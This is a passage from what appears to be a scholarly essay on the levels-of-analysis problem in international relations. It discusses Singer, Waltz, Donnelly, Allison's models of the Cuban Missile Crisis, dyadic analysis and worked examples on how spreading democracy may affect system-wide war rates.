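The remark about the blender is a fair answer to the crudest version of that charge. Someone who thought the problem was only about levels could hope to solve it by estimating how much each level contributes, and Hollis and Smith denied that this would work. But Wendt's complaint may still hold in a subtler form. A debate about the state and the bureaucracy can easily become a debate about whether the larger explains the smaller or the reverse. That is still a question about the direction of causation, and it leaves out what makes something a state or a bureaucracy.

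Researchers can choose a level of analysis without deciding whether a whole is more than its parts. A researcher may look for causes in the international system while believing that the system is only states and their dealings with each other, or study a single ministry while believing that it is more than its officials. Singer asked mainly how to study international relations, so scholars on either side of the agent–structure debate can accept his advice.

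### When an outside cause is a systemic one

Waltz's 1979 book added another pair of terms, reductionist and systemic. An approach is reductionist if "the whole is understood by knowing the attributes and the interactions of its parts". A theory is systemic if it places causes at the international level. The first definition is about whether knowing the parts is enough to understand the whole, and the second is about where the causes are. A theory could therefore be both, if it put all its causes outside the state but still treated international politics as nothing more than states acting on each other.

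In a footnote to *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), a review of Waltz's book, John Ruggie complains of "inordinate confusion" arising from the usual interpretation of the levels-of-analysis problem. People join the words "international" and "system" and then assume that any model with international factors is systemic. Ruggie agrees with Waltz that most scholars who use the language of systems in fact explain events by the states and their interactions. If a government buys weapons because its neighbour has bought some, the cause lies outside that government's borders, but it is another state's action rather than a feature of the system.

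By Waltz's definition of structure, Singer's leading example of a system-level statement seems to describe what states do within an unchanged structure. Singer wrote of a system that "bipolarises", by which he seems to have meant that its states divide into two opposing coalitions. Ruggie explains that for Waltz the number of great powers determines whether a system is bipolar. If several great powers form two opposing alliances, the structure stays the same, because alliances are only a means by which states pursue their interests.

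### From levels of analysis to levels of organisation

Jack Donnelly, a more recent critic, argues in *Systems, levels, and structural theory* (2019) that Waltz failed his own test. Waltz began with a systemic idea, Donnelly says, but ended with an analytic theory, one that breaks a system into parts. He described a system as a structure plus interacting units. This made structure a separate thing that acts on states from outside, and it left the states with no character of their own. Donnelly blames this partly on the habit of thinking in levels and units.

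Donnelly develops the alternative in a 2023 book. Its third chapter, *From Levels of Analysis to Levels of Organization*, objects that scholars who use levels of analysis treat the causes at each level as independent variables, each a distinct source of explanation. The formula for the chance of war is an example, with one term each for the leader, the state and the system. In levels of organisation, the things at one level are parts of the things at the next, as cells are parts of tissues and tissues are parts of organs. Donnelly regards these levels as features of the world, not devices that researchers adopt for convenience.

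The opening chapter, *Systems and Relations*, defines a system as a bounded set of components of particular types, arranged in definite ways and operating in a specific fashion. Some of what a system produces is emergent, meaning that the parts would not have produced it without that organisation. Sometimes the arrangement alone is enough to explain the result, as when carbon forms diamond or graphite. In living things and societies, how the parts operate usually matters too. Explanations have to run both from the parts up to the whole and from the whole down to the parts, and no level is more fundamental than another.

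Singer let scholars choose whichever level suited their research, as long as they kept to it within a study. Under Donnelly's approach, a study that stays at one level is incomplete. He allows scholars to study the parts on their own and grants that this often produces valuable knowledge, but he thinks an adequate understanding also requires knowledge of the whole. Morton Kaplan's book, which Singer thought came closest to covering both levels, is also Donnelly's leading example of the systems theories that international relations scholars produced after the Second World War. Donnelly says that such projects failed and that social scientists had pushed them to the margins by the 1970s.

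Singer's two kinds of statement would also be more closely related than he thought. His state-level proposition mentions a powerful actor, a rival of about equal strength and some weaker neighbours. Nobody could identify any of these by examining one state alone, so the proposition already contains some information about how the states are arranged.

What counts as a part can depend on the arrangement too. Ruggie borrows an illustration from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a medieval king of France sending three letters on the same day: one to the count of Flanders, his unruly vassal; one to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who drew a regular pension from the French king; and one to the king of Sicily, who ruled a sovereign state but was also a prince of the French royal house. A researcher would have trouble listing the states in that system before asking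 how they interacted.

Translation is still needed. Yurdusev reports an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel that helps show why. The example lists all the odd whole numbers first, then all the even ones.

1, 3, 5, … , 2, 4, 6, …

If we combine the odd numbers and the even numbers as two unordered collections, the result has the same members as the list but lacks its order, so the list is more than this sum of its parts. But the missing order is not mysterious, and anyone who also knows the rule for ordering the numbers can rebuild the list.

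International politics may be like this. The example of the ten weaker states needed an extra premise about how they influence each other. That premise describes their organisation, and a scholar can state it. If so, Singer was right to ask for a translation, and Donnelly adds an account of what it should contain.

Donnelly makes the stronger claim that an international system has properties that nobody could understand through even the most intensive study of its components and their interactions. If he is right, some statements about the system can never be translated into statements about states, whereas Singer said only that they could not be translated yet. The carbon example doesn't establish this claim, since chemists can explain the hardness of diamond by how its atoms bond. Donnelly asks readers to accept the systemic perspective for the sake of argument, which is reasonable in an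 opening chapter but is not evidence for it.

Ray suggests a more modest standard, under which studying the system adds nothing if summing what its parts do is enough to predict what happens in it. A researcher could therefore calculate how much conflict to expect from the states or pairs of states alone and compare it with how much occurred. A large difference would suggest that something at the system level mattered, although the researcher could also have missed a fact about the states.

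Levels of organisation also require smaller units to fit inside larger ones, and in social life they often do not. Every cell in a liver is part of that liver and of no other organ. But a person can be a citizen of two countries and work for a company that operates in forty, and that company is not part of any one state. Before using Donnelly's levels, a scholar would have to show that the actors form parts and wholes, whereas Singer's levels require only a decision about what to study.

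## Individuals, bureaucracies and pairs of states as further levels

Singer compared only two levels, the system and the state. Scholars have since added individuals and government departments, which are below the state, and pairs of states, which are between the state and the system. Researchers can look for causes at each added level, and at some they also find something new to explain.

### When a model can leave individuals out

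Verba (1961), in *Assumptions of Rationality and Non-Rationality in Models of the International System*, calls it a truism that whatever a state does is done by individuals, but adds that nobody can adequately understand international relations through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals alone. He asks when someone who studies the system can ignore the people making the decisions. This question follows naturally from Singer's article, which appeared in a book Verba co-edited.

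According to Verba, a model can leave out individuals if either of two conditions holds. The first is that individual decision-making only slightly affects how nations behave towards each other. The second is that its effect varies at random among the events the scholar wants to explain, for instance because it comes from personal quirks. In both cases, including individuals would complicate the model for little gain. But if a model without them explains events very imperfectly, he thinks including them may be worth the extra effort.

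The random case is less obvious, but an invented example illustrates it. Half of all leaders are cautious and half are reckless, and chance determines which kind is in office when a crisis comes. A crisis leads to war 10 per cent of the time under a cautious leader and 30 per cent under a reckless one, so 100 crises should produce about 20 wars. A scholar who ignored leaders and assumed a 20 per cent chance of war in every crisis would expect the same total, even though war is three times as likely under a reckless leader.

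Now suppose that reckless leaders are in office for 80 per cent of the crises in tense periods, but for only 20 per cent of those in calm periods:

tense: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

calm: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

A scholar who ignored leaders would attribute the gap of 12 percentage points to the system, although the leaders account for all of it. (If tension is what brings reckless leaders to power, the scholar would be half right.)

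Randomness also helps only those who study many events. In any single crisis of the first kind, the flat estimate is wrong by 10 points whoever is in office, and there are no other crises to cancel out the error. Verba makes the related point that one person's quirks have no discernible effect on policy among the general public, but might have a great effect in the small group that makes foreign policy.

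Personality can help explain why some people think in rigid stereotypes. But Verba thinks that Russia's actions and its changing relations with the United States explain better than personality why Americans' image of Russia changed from largely favourable to unfavourable between 1942 and 1948.

Verba distinguishes unconscious motives from inappropriate ones. An official who responds to an international crisis by thinking about promotion has an inappropriate motive but may be calculating consciously. To understand this official, a researcher needs to know how the organisation hands out promotions.

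### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. After a week of secret discussions, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually withdrew the missiles. Kennedy estimated that the odds of disaster had been between one in three and even.

The political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban Missile Crisis to compare three ways of explaining what governments do. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) illustrates them with a chess game in which an observer sees the moves on a screen but not how they are made. At first the observer would assume that a single player was trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that loosely allied organisations were each moving pieces by a fixed routine,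 or that several players with different aims were bargaining over the moves. Allison developed the argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971).

The rational-actor model treats a government as one person who chooses the best means to its goals. It works best for explaining why the United States would want a blockade. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. A blockade was firmer than a protest but, unlike an air strike, would not begin by killing Russians. It also left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any clash would be in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger.

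This explanation is persuasive, but explanations of this kind may be too easy to produce. Allison concedes that an imaginative analyst can always find some rationale for what a government did. If Kennedy had ordered the air strike, analysts could have explained it as a way to destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire.

The organisational model treats a government as a collection of large organisations that follow established routines. Leaders can choose among these routines but can rarely invent new ones in a crisis. Allison's example from 1914 is Tsar Nicholas II, who could order full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army was not organised for partial mobilisation.

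In the Cuban crisis, this model is best at explaining when the Americans discovered the missiles. On 4 October a committee of intelligence officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the plane did not photograph the area until 14 October. In Allison's account, much of the delay came from a quarrel over whose job it was. The Defense Department wanted an Air Force pilot to fly, in case somebody shot the plane down. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s were better equipped to avoid Soviet missiles. The State Department pressed for something less risky, such as a drone. A single person worried about nuclear missiles would have been very unlikely to wait ten days for such reasons.

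The bargaining model, which Allison calls bureaucratic or governmental politics, treats a government's action as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, aims and amounts of power. It is best at explaining why Kennedy gave up the air strike, which he and most of his advisers had wanted at first. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for the blockade. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, joined them. Kennedy trusted these three advisers most and was less comfortable with those who still wanted to bomb. In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, Allison and Zelikow (1999) judge that if McNamara had been less assured, the president could well have chosen the air strike in the first day or two.

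The bargaining explanation depends partly on the organisational one. The strongest argument against the air strike was that the Air Force could not guarantee that a limited attack would destroy all the missiles. Air Force planners had started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. Their manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so they thought they would have to bomb widely. In the second week of the crisis, a closer look showed that moving the missiles would take six days. This made a limited strike a real option, but Kennedy had already announced the blockade.

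### One event or three?

The models seem to explain different things: a choice, a date and a change of mind. If so, they are hardly rivals. Allison says that he applies all three to "the same problem", the American blockade. But he also says that each model frames the puzzle in its own way and has its own unit of analysis. For the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba, the questions are roughly these:

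| Model | What the analyst asks | What the analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | Why did the Soviet Union decide to do this? | A goal that made it a reasonable choice |
| Organisational | Which organisations produced which parts of what happened? | Routines that were already in place |
| Bargaining | Who bargained with whom, and with what results? | The officials' power, manoeuvres and misunderstandings |

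Allison partly reconciles these by defining what he was explaining as the actions of national governments. He meant everything a government's employees do about an issue, such as the U-2 flight, the discussions in Washington and the ships at sea. He deliberately left out theories of the international system. In all three models, what is explained therefore stays at the state level, and only the location of the cause changes. An analyst can cite both a routine and a bargain as causes of the blockade without first solving Singer's problem.

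The question "Why did the United States blockade Cuba?" can mean why the government did not ignore the Soviet missiles there, why it acted in late October rather than sooner, or why it chose a blockade over bombing. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

Allison and Zelikow recognise the difficulty in a part of their last chapter headed "Different Answers or Different Questions?" They treat the rational-actor model as a first approximation. In 1962 the Soviet Union had suitable missiles, an ally in Cuba and reason to worry about the American nuclear build-up. Someone who knew this, they suggest, might have put the chance of Soviet missiles in Cuba at one in three or more. To explain why the missiles actually appeared, the analyst has to look inside the Soviet government. On this view, the models answer the same question in increasing detail. This view fits the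 Soviet decision better than it fits the date of the U-2 photographs, because an analyst using the rational-actor model would have had little reason to ask about that date.

The models compete more directly when analysts use them to estimate a risk. Writing in the late 1990s, Allison and Zelikow ask whether nuclear weapons had become more or less likely to explode on American soil since the end of the Cold War. The rational-actor model suggests that the danger had fallen, because Russia was no longer hostile, though its intentions could change. The organisational model points to decaying Russian warning systems, which might report an attack that was not happening, and to the roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons in Russian storage, which somebody might steal. The bargaining model raises the question of who could launch the weapons when the government was failing to pay the troops in charge of them.

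Allison and Zelikow conclude that the danger had increased substantially. They have no formula for combining the three assessments, and ask readers to weigh the factors and add their own good sense. A reader who thought hostile intentions mattered much more than stolen weapons could accept all their facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Criticisms of the bureaucratic models

Early readers had trouble telling the organisational and bargaining models apart. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, blame this on unstated assumptions. They classify models by whether there is one decision-maker, several with the same goals or several with conflicting goals; whether the decision-makers are perfectly rational; and whether they have complete information. This gives 12 types (3 × 2 × 2).

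The rational-actor model clearly has one perfectly rational, fully informed decision-maker. The other two models are harder to classify. The organisational model seems to describe people with limited reasoning who follow simple rules and might all want the same thing, but Allison also describes organisations that pursue their own narrow priorities. The bargaining model seems to describe shrewd players with conflicting goals, but these players also misunderstand each other and overlook things. Both models may therefore belong to the same type, in which several imperfectly rational and poorly informed decision-makers disagree about goals.

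An analyst has to know what distinguishes the models to say which of them the quarrel over the U-2 supports. The CIA and the Air Force each had settled views about their own jobs, as one would expect from the organisational model, but they were also bargaining, which fits the governmental politics model.

Bendor and Hammond would separate the two models and clarify each before anyone tries to combine them. For example, researchers could study how organisations that share a goal still fail to coordinate, without bringing in conflict. Allison, by contrast, had merged the two models in a 1972 article with Morton Halperin.

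Bendor and Hammond also find the rational-actor model too simple, because it neglects governments' uncertainty about each other's motives and abilities. They find the bargaining model too complex in some ways. Allison had already admitted something similar, writing that the bargaining model often requires an overwhelming amount of information and that many details of the bargaining may be superfluous.

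Another difficulty is that the crisis does not support very well the slogan "where you stand depends on where you sit", which means that officials' jobs determine their opinions. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, all worked in the Defense Department, but the chiefs wanted to invade Cuba and McNamara opposed even the air strike. Robert Kennedy had influence because he was the president's brother, and his job as attorney general had little to do with it.

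Allison answers that the players are also people, who bring their own temperaments and commitments to the job. He claims that jobs reliably predict opinions on large classes of issues, such as budgets and weapons purchases, where the navy can be expected to argue for ships. This is reasonable, but the more an analyst relies on temperament, the less the bureaucracy explains.

The president's role raises a similar doubt. Kennedy chose his advisers, and the supporters of the blockade prevailed largely because he trusted them. A sceptic could say that the bargaining merely helped him discover what he wanted. Allison regards the president as the most powerful of several powerful players. The evidence from the crisis fits both views. Allison and Zelikow point out that if this had been Kennedy's first crisis, the group would have had different members. This suggests that membership mattered, but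 also that much depended on whom the president chose.

The second edition revises the models in reply to critics but keeps the structure of the book. Its preface acknowledges that new evidence had shown some of the original explanations to be incorrect. Allison and Zelikow still conclude that several overlapping and competing models are the best that anyone can do at present. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the conceptual problems of the first. Using several models is sensible, but it makes the approach as a whole hard to refute. Together, the models can accommodate goals, routines, bargains and personalities, so it is difficult to think of a fact about the crisis that would count against all three.

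### A ladder of disputes

McNamara's disagreement with the chiefs raises the question of how far a department determines what its members think. In the *Introduction* to *Explaining and Understanding International Relations*, Hollis and Smith (1990) arrange such questions as a ladder. On each step, one side explains the parts by the whole ("top-down") and the other explains the whole by its parts ("bottom-up").

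The highest-level dispute is about whether the international system determines what states do or is only the sum of what they do. If the system determines everything, a scholar can stop there, but if states contribute something of their own, the scholar has to ask where that contribution comes from. This leads to a second dispute, about whether a state responds to its situation as a single rational agent or its behaviour results from bargains among its agencies. If the agencies contribute something of their own, a third dispute follows, about whether a bureaucracy's demands dictate its members' choices or those choices explain what the bureaucracy does.

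The state is therefore the part in the dispute about the system and the whole in the dispute about bureaucracies. A rational-actor model that explains a crisis by the choices of two governments is bottom-up in the first dispute and top-down in the second. Calling the model "state-level" hides its disagreement with both systemic and bureaucratic explanations.

The ladder is about the direction of explanation and does not supply the translation Singer asked for. A scholar who is sure that states determine the system's character still has to work out how they do so.

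Hollis and Smith admit that their ladder of levels is artificial and that arguments at one level often depend on what is at issue at another. For example, people who think of the state as a single rational agent object to Waltz's theory of the system, and so do people who think the state's internal organisation matters. Hollis and Smith also disagreed about which level to favour, with Hollis leaning slightly towards the individual and Smith slightly towards the larger whole.

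### Firms and markets

Waltz thought the dispute about bureaucracies and the state rested on a mistake. Ray quotes his 1979 complaint that offering bureaucratic politics as an alternative to the state-as-actor approach is like offering a theory of the firm as an alternative to a theory of the market, which Waltz said no competent economist would do.

Economists use a theory of the market to explain prices and quantities through the interactions among many firms and customers, and a theory of the firm to explain what happens inside one company. If a tax on flour raises the price of bread in every shop, a study of how one bakery's managers get along will neither confirm nor refute the economist's explanation. In the same way, Waltz thought, a study of quarrels in Washington could not replace a theory of how states interact.

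Ray answers that economists disagree on how the two kinds of theory are related. Waltz even accused Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, of confusing them. Economists usually place both kinds within microeconomics. Dissatisfaction with treating the firm as a black box helped produce principal–agent theory, which deals with people who act on others' behalf but have interests of their own. Ray cites the political scientist James Fearon, who finds this theory analogous to research on how a state's institutions affect who controls its foreign policy.

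Ray accepts that theories of firms and theories of markets deal with different things, so he does not fully answer Waltz's objection. The objection's weakness is Waltz's choice of comparison. The state-as-actor approach, as Allison describes it, explains what one government does. Its counterpart in economics is the old theory of the firm as a single profit-maximising actor, and principal–agent theory is a real alternative to that. Hollis and Smith similarly liken the dispute about bureaucracies to one among economists about whether firms respond rationally to the market or need to be analysed by their internal organisation.

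Allison did not offer bureaucratic politics as a replacement for balance-of-power theory, since he had excluded theories of the international system from the start. Waltz's criticism would be right about anyone who did.

### Pairs of states

One government can impose a blockade, but whether it leads to war depends on at least two governments. Allison and Zelikow warn that the internal politics of Washington and Moscow, both poorly understood, could interact to produce a nuclear war. Explaining why there was no war in 1962 requires studying both governments and their dealings with each other.

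The political scientist John Vasquez argued in 1999 that the usual levels leave out the dyad, a pair of states treated as one case. In a passage that Ray quotes, he says the dyad is "turning out to be the most important level". His main reason is that researchers who examined what pairs of states do to each other had been more successful at analysing foreign policy and at identifying after the fact when wars would have begun.

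Some causes of war are also properties of a pair of states, or dyad, such as a shared border, an alliance or a ratio of military strength. Examining either state alone would not reveal them, and they are not properties of the whole system. The dyadic level also includes causes outside a state, such as a neighbour's purchase of weapons, which Ruggie did not want scholars to call systemic.

A system of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 states form 190 pairs. Studying pairs gives researchers many more cases to compare, but the cases are not independent. If five states fight four others in a single war, 20 pairs are at war. A researcher who treated them as 20 separate wars would greatly overstate the evidence.

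Ray accepts that studying dyads is useful but thinks Vasquez claims too much. The standard method records whether a pair of states was in conflict, but not what each did to the other. Austria-Hungary and Serbia count as one pair at war in 1914, whichever of them attacked. Ray prefers directed dyads, which show who acted against whom by treating Austria-Hungary's behaviour towards Serbia and Serbia's towards Austria-Hungary as separate cases. Twenty states then form 380 cases.

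Even directed dyads can leave out what matters most. In an example Allison uses, Hans Morgenthau explains the First World War by every great power's fear of a change in the European balance of power. This fear led Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia, Germany to support Austria-Hungary, Russia to support Serbia, and France to support Russia. A researcher who looked only at Germany and France would struggle to explain why they went to war in the summer of 1914, because the quarrel that triggered the war was in the Balkans.

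Pairs of states also fit badly into a hierarchy of levels. A ministry belongs to one state, but in a system of 20 states each state belongs to 19 pairs. Donnelly's levels of organisation, in which smaller things are parts of larger ones, therefore have no obvious place for pairs.

### Which scheme?

Singer asked scholars to choose a level before beginning each study. Onuf argues that, with so many schemes of levels available, the problem has become which scheme to choose. He finds no simple answer, and also asks whether a field divided into levels faithfully represents the world it studies.

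Scholars have placed Morgenthau at three different levels. Waltz put him in the first image, human nature, and Singer moved him to the third, the state system. Allison then made him a leading example of the rational-actor model, because he explained particular events as reasonable choices by governments. All three descriptions are fair, since Waltz was asking where the causes in Morgenthau's theory began, Singer what the theory was about, and Allison how Morgenthau explained an event. A scholar has to decide which of these questions to ask before choosing a scheme.

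## Translating findings between levels: the case of democracy and war

Scholars of democracy and war have written out a translation from one level to another and tested it. They began with a finding about pairs of states, that democracies rarely if ever fight wars against each other. Jack Levy called this "as close as anything we have to an empirical law in international relations", a line quoted in a review of the evidence by Ray (1998), *Does Democracy Cause Peace?*

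The lack of wars between democracies could have been due to chance, because about 99 per cent of all pairs of states are at peace in an average year, and until recently few states were democracies. In 1989 Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali tested this with 271,904 observations of pairs of states from 1816 to 1976. They found no wars between democracies, significantly fewer than chance would have produced.

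A few cases are still awkward. *Peace and Democracy* (Gleditsch, 2008) discusses Britain's declaration of war on Finland during the Second World War, when both were democracies. Britain acted under pressure from Stalin, and Gleditsch says no fighting followed between Finland and the Western democracies. Researchers usually call a conflict a war only after about 1,000 battle deaths.

### From pairs to the whole system

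If democracies do not fight each other, it seems to follow that a world with more democracies will have fewer wars. Gleditsch says that most writers on the question assumed this. But most studies of single states over the whole period since the Napoleonic Wars have found that democracies take part in wars about as often as other states do, so one might instead expect more democracies to make no difference.

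Neither follows from the finding behind it. Some steps between levels, however, need no extra premise. As Ray points out, if democracies never start wars, they never start wars against each other. But if they only avoid starting wars against each other, they might still start many against autocracies, and a scholar would need to know how many such wars they start to tell how more democracies would affect the system.

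Gleditsch and Hegre (1997) combined the two findings in *Peace and Democracy*. If democracies never fight each other but still fight as often as other states, all their wars must be against autocracies. A mixed pair, with one democracy and one autocracy, must therefore be more likely to go to war than a pair of autocracies. They concluded that as democracy spreads, war should first become more common and then less common.

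Counting pairs shows why. Twenty autocracies form 190 autocratic pairs. When one of them becomes a democracy, 19 of those pairs become mixed and none become democratic. A second new democracy turns 18 more autocratic pairs into mixed ones and one mixed pair into a democratic one. The number of mixed pairs starts to fall only with the eleventh new democracy, which turns nine autocratic pairs into mixed ones and ten mixed pairs into democratic ones.

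For a large number of states, let d be the share that are democracies, a the war rate of autocratic pairs and m the war rate of mixed pairs. Democratic pairs have a rate of zero. The average war rate for all pairs is then

W = a(1 − d)² + 2m·d(1 − d)

Suppose that mixed pairs are twice as warlike as autocratic ones, so that a = 1 and m = 2. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of democracies | Autocratic pairs | Mixed pairs | Democratic pairs | War rate W |
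|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The world has to become two-thirds democratic before it is as peaceful as it was with no democracies at all. More generally, the peak comes when

d = (m − a)/(2m − a)

which is always below one half. If m is no greater than a, there is no rise, and the tempting inference turns out to be correct. (A similar question arises about AI developers, since a larger share of careful ones need not make the whole field safer.)

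The formula also limits the finding about single states, because democracies and autocracies cannot be equally warlike in every period if the rates for pairs stay fixed. A democracy fights only autocracies, so its war rate is proportional to (1 − d)m, while an autocracy's is proportional to (1 − d)a + dm. With the invented figures, the two are equal only when a third of states are democracies. When a tenth are, democracies should fight more than autocracies (1.8 against 1.1), and when half are, they should fight less (1.0 against 1.5). This fits part of the record, since Gleditsch reports that democracies have been somewhat less involved in war during and since the Cold War.

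### What the translation assumes

This is the kind of translation that Singer asked for, and it is explicit enough for others to see where it could fail.

The formula treats all pairs of states as equally able to fight, but most wars are between neighbours. A hypothetical world might have two equally large regions, with states fighting only within their own region and at the same rates as before. If one region is entirely democratic and the other has no democracies, no mixed pairs can fight. The regions' war rates are then 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If each region is half democratic, the average is 1.25. Half the world's states are democracies in both cases, but the second has two and a half times as much war.

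Gleditsch therefore thinks a regional perspective is probably more relevant. In Europe, democracy may already be common enough that its further spread would reduce war. In a region with few democracies, such as the Middle East, authoritarian governments might see a new democracy as a challenge, and new wars could follow.

The formula also assumes that the war rate of each kind of pair stays fixed. Raknerud and Hegre (1997), in *The Hazard of War*, show that this assumption fails as the number of countries grows. Going from 20 states to 190 multiplies the number of pairs by almost 95, and if the war rate per pair stayed constant, the number of pairs at war would grow by the same factor. But many of the new pairs would consist of small, distant countries with neither the means nor a reason to fight each other. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) question the related assumption that a difference in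 regime causes about as much conflict in one period as in another.

The formula also doesn't allow states to learn from each other. Mitchell, Gates and Hegre (1999), in *Evolution in Democracy-War Dynamics*, argue that as democracies become more numerous, their rules and norms become more common in international relations generally. Autocracies might then settle more of their quarrels with democracies peacefully. Suppose that m falls steadily from 2 to 0 as the share of democracies rises from 0 to 1, instead of staying at 2. The war rate then peaks at 1.16, when a sixth of states are democracies, and returns to its starting level when about 36 per cent are. In this example, learning nearly halves the range of democratic shares over which the war rate is above its starting level.

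Finally, the formula treats the share of democracies as changing for reasons unrelated to war. But democracies tend to win the wars they join, and governments that lose wars often fall. Germany and Japan became democracies after losing the Second World War. If war spreads democracy, a researcher who finds that the two rose together cannot assume that democracy caused the wars.

### Tests on the whole system

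Maoz and Abdolali had tested for a link between democracy and conflict at the system level eight years before Gleditsch and Hegre's article. According to McLaughlin's *The Systemic Democratic Peace* (1997), they used yearly figures from 1817 to 1976 to test whether the shares of democratic and autocratic pairs of states, and the variety of regimes in the system, were related to the amount of conflict. They counted both wars and militarised disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force.

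Years with a larger share of democratic pairs tended to have more disputes but fewer wars. The same was true of autocratic pairs, so the results did not show that democracy in particular was the source of peace. In the nineteenth century, larger shares of either kind of pair were associated with less of most types of conflict. A greater variety of regimes was associated with more disputes and more wars, as one would expect if mixed pairs are the dangerous ones.

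Gleditsch and Hegre's test gave their curve some support. Democracy and war increased together before the Second World War, and afterwards democracy increased while war declined. Gleditsch later called the support from such figures "tentative". That seems right, because one rise followed by one fall is close to a single observation, and much else changed in 1945, including the arrival of nuclear weapons.

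The timing is also a problem. By McLaughlin's count, the share of democracies grew from 4 per cent in 1816 to 42 per cent in 1992. With the invented rates in the table, this growth would raise W from 1.08 to a peak of 1.33 and then lower it only to 1.31. The peak would come earlier if mixed pairs fought only slightly more often than autocratic ones, but then the rise before it would be tiny. So if war declined a lot after 1945, the changing mix of pairs can explain only a small part of the decline.

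Other researchers found different patterns. *Costs and Demands* (Senese 1997) mainly examines how the international system makes aggression costly for states. Ray quotes its finding that, contrary to expectation, a higher proportion of democracies "may actually help breed more conflict". This could be the rising part of the curve, or the curve may never fall.

McLaughlin thought scholars should stop deriving the system's behaviour from findings at other levels, partly because the finding about single states was in dispute. She drew on Immanuel Kant's writings on perpetual peace to develop a system-level theory in which war encourages democracy and democracy then reduces war. She tested it on data from 1816 to 1988, using equations that let war and democracy affect each other. A larger share of democracies was associated with a smaller share of states at war, and war was associated with a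 later increase in democracies.

McLaughlin also divided the data into overlapping periods of 30, 40 and 50 years. The peaceful effect of democracy was not statistically significant until the First World War and was strongest after the Second. This fits poorly with a fixed curve, under which democracy should have increased war in the early periods, but it is what one would expect if norms spread slowly.

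Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and her co-authors reached similar conclusions with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that allows the estimated effect to change over time. Ray reports that they found no sign of a rise and fall. He adds that, as they acknowledged, their method makes it hard to detect a period in which democracy increases war. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against Gleditsch and Hegre than it first appears.

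In *Ripples from the Waves?*, Crescenzi and Enterline (1999) asked whether changes in democracy helped to predict later changes in war, and the reverse, both globally and within regions from 1816 to 1992. The strength and direction of the relationship varied between regions and periods. They concluded that regions were a more promising subject than the whole globe. Ray notes that they had to make many choices, such as where to draw the line between democracies and other states, how to define a region and how long to wait for an effect. Almost every time they changed the focus or form of the analysis, the result changed or disappeared.

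Maoz returned to the question in 2001 and counted only democracies that had dealings with each other, for instance because they were in the same region. Ray reports that as the proportion of these "networked" democracies grew, there were fewer disputes and wars. Together with the results for regions, this suggests that the weakest premise in the translation is that all pairs of states are alike.

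### Who attacked whom

Ray has a more basic objection to all these tests. The researchers began with the idea that democracies and autocracies behave differently, but measured conflict in a way that hides the difference. A system-wide total combines attacks by democracies on autocracies, by autocracies on democracies, and by each kind on its own. Most of the studies also counted states that joined a war later, whether they chose to or were dragged in.

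A decline in the total can therefore mislead. Suppose that at first there are no wars between democracies, four between democracies and autocracies, and eight between autocracies. Democracy then spreads. The democracies no longer have a powerful common enemy and fight two wars among themselves, while the outnumbered autocracies draw together and fight only two. If the number of mixed wars stays at four, the total falls from twelve to eight, even though democracies have become worse at keeping peace with each other. (The numbers are invented, but the story is adapted from one of Ray's.)

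Ray again proposes using directed dyads, which distinguish attackers from targets. In preliminary figures for 1816 to 1992, democracies were significantly less likely than autocracies to start wars against democracies, but just as likely to start wars against autocracies. Democracies also attacked autocracies slightly more often than autocracies attacked them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

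Ray also found that autocracies were more likely to attack other autocracies than to attack democracies, which is a problem for Gleditsch and Hegre's curve. In an autocratic pair, either state may attack the other, and both do so at the higher rate. In a mixed pair, the democracy attacks at about that rate but the autocracy attacks at a lower one. Mixed pairs may therefore have been no more warlike than autocratic pairs. If m equals a, the formula reduces to

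W = a(1 − d²)

and the war rate falls from the start, slowly at first.

The evidence on this premise is divided. According to McLaughlin, Gleditsch and Hegre found that mixed pairs were more likely than autocratic pairs to enter a new war, to be at war and to have militarised disputes. Ray accepts that studies of other periods, or of disputes short of war, may find something of an "autocratic peace". A more recent study, described in The World's *Checking Democratic Peace Part II* (2021), also suggests one. It classifies each pair of states by their average level of democracy and the difference between their levels. Pairs with a higher average were less likely to go to war, but two clear autocracies were also unlikely to fight.

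Part of the disagreement may come from coalitions, because a single war between ten democracies and one autocracy counts as ten mixed pairs at war. Gleditsch notes that democracies join alliances more often than other states and tend to enter wars late, sometimes with little at stake. The Netherlands, for example, lost only about 100 people in the Korean War. Ray's figures only partly avoid this problem, because they include attacks that states made after a larger war had begun.

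Ray would not accept even a perfect curve as evidence that the system itself mattered, since the curve would only reflect what pairs of states were doing. He suggests, as a hypothesis about the system, that democracies as a group become more assertive towards autocracies as the number of democracies grows. This hypothesis would not predict which democracy would become more assertive, or towards whom. To test it, a researcher would have to look at the whole group and also keep track of who attacked whom.

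### The reverse error

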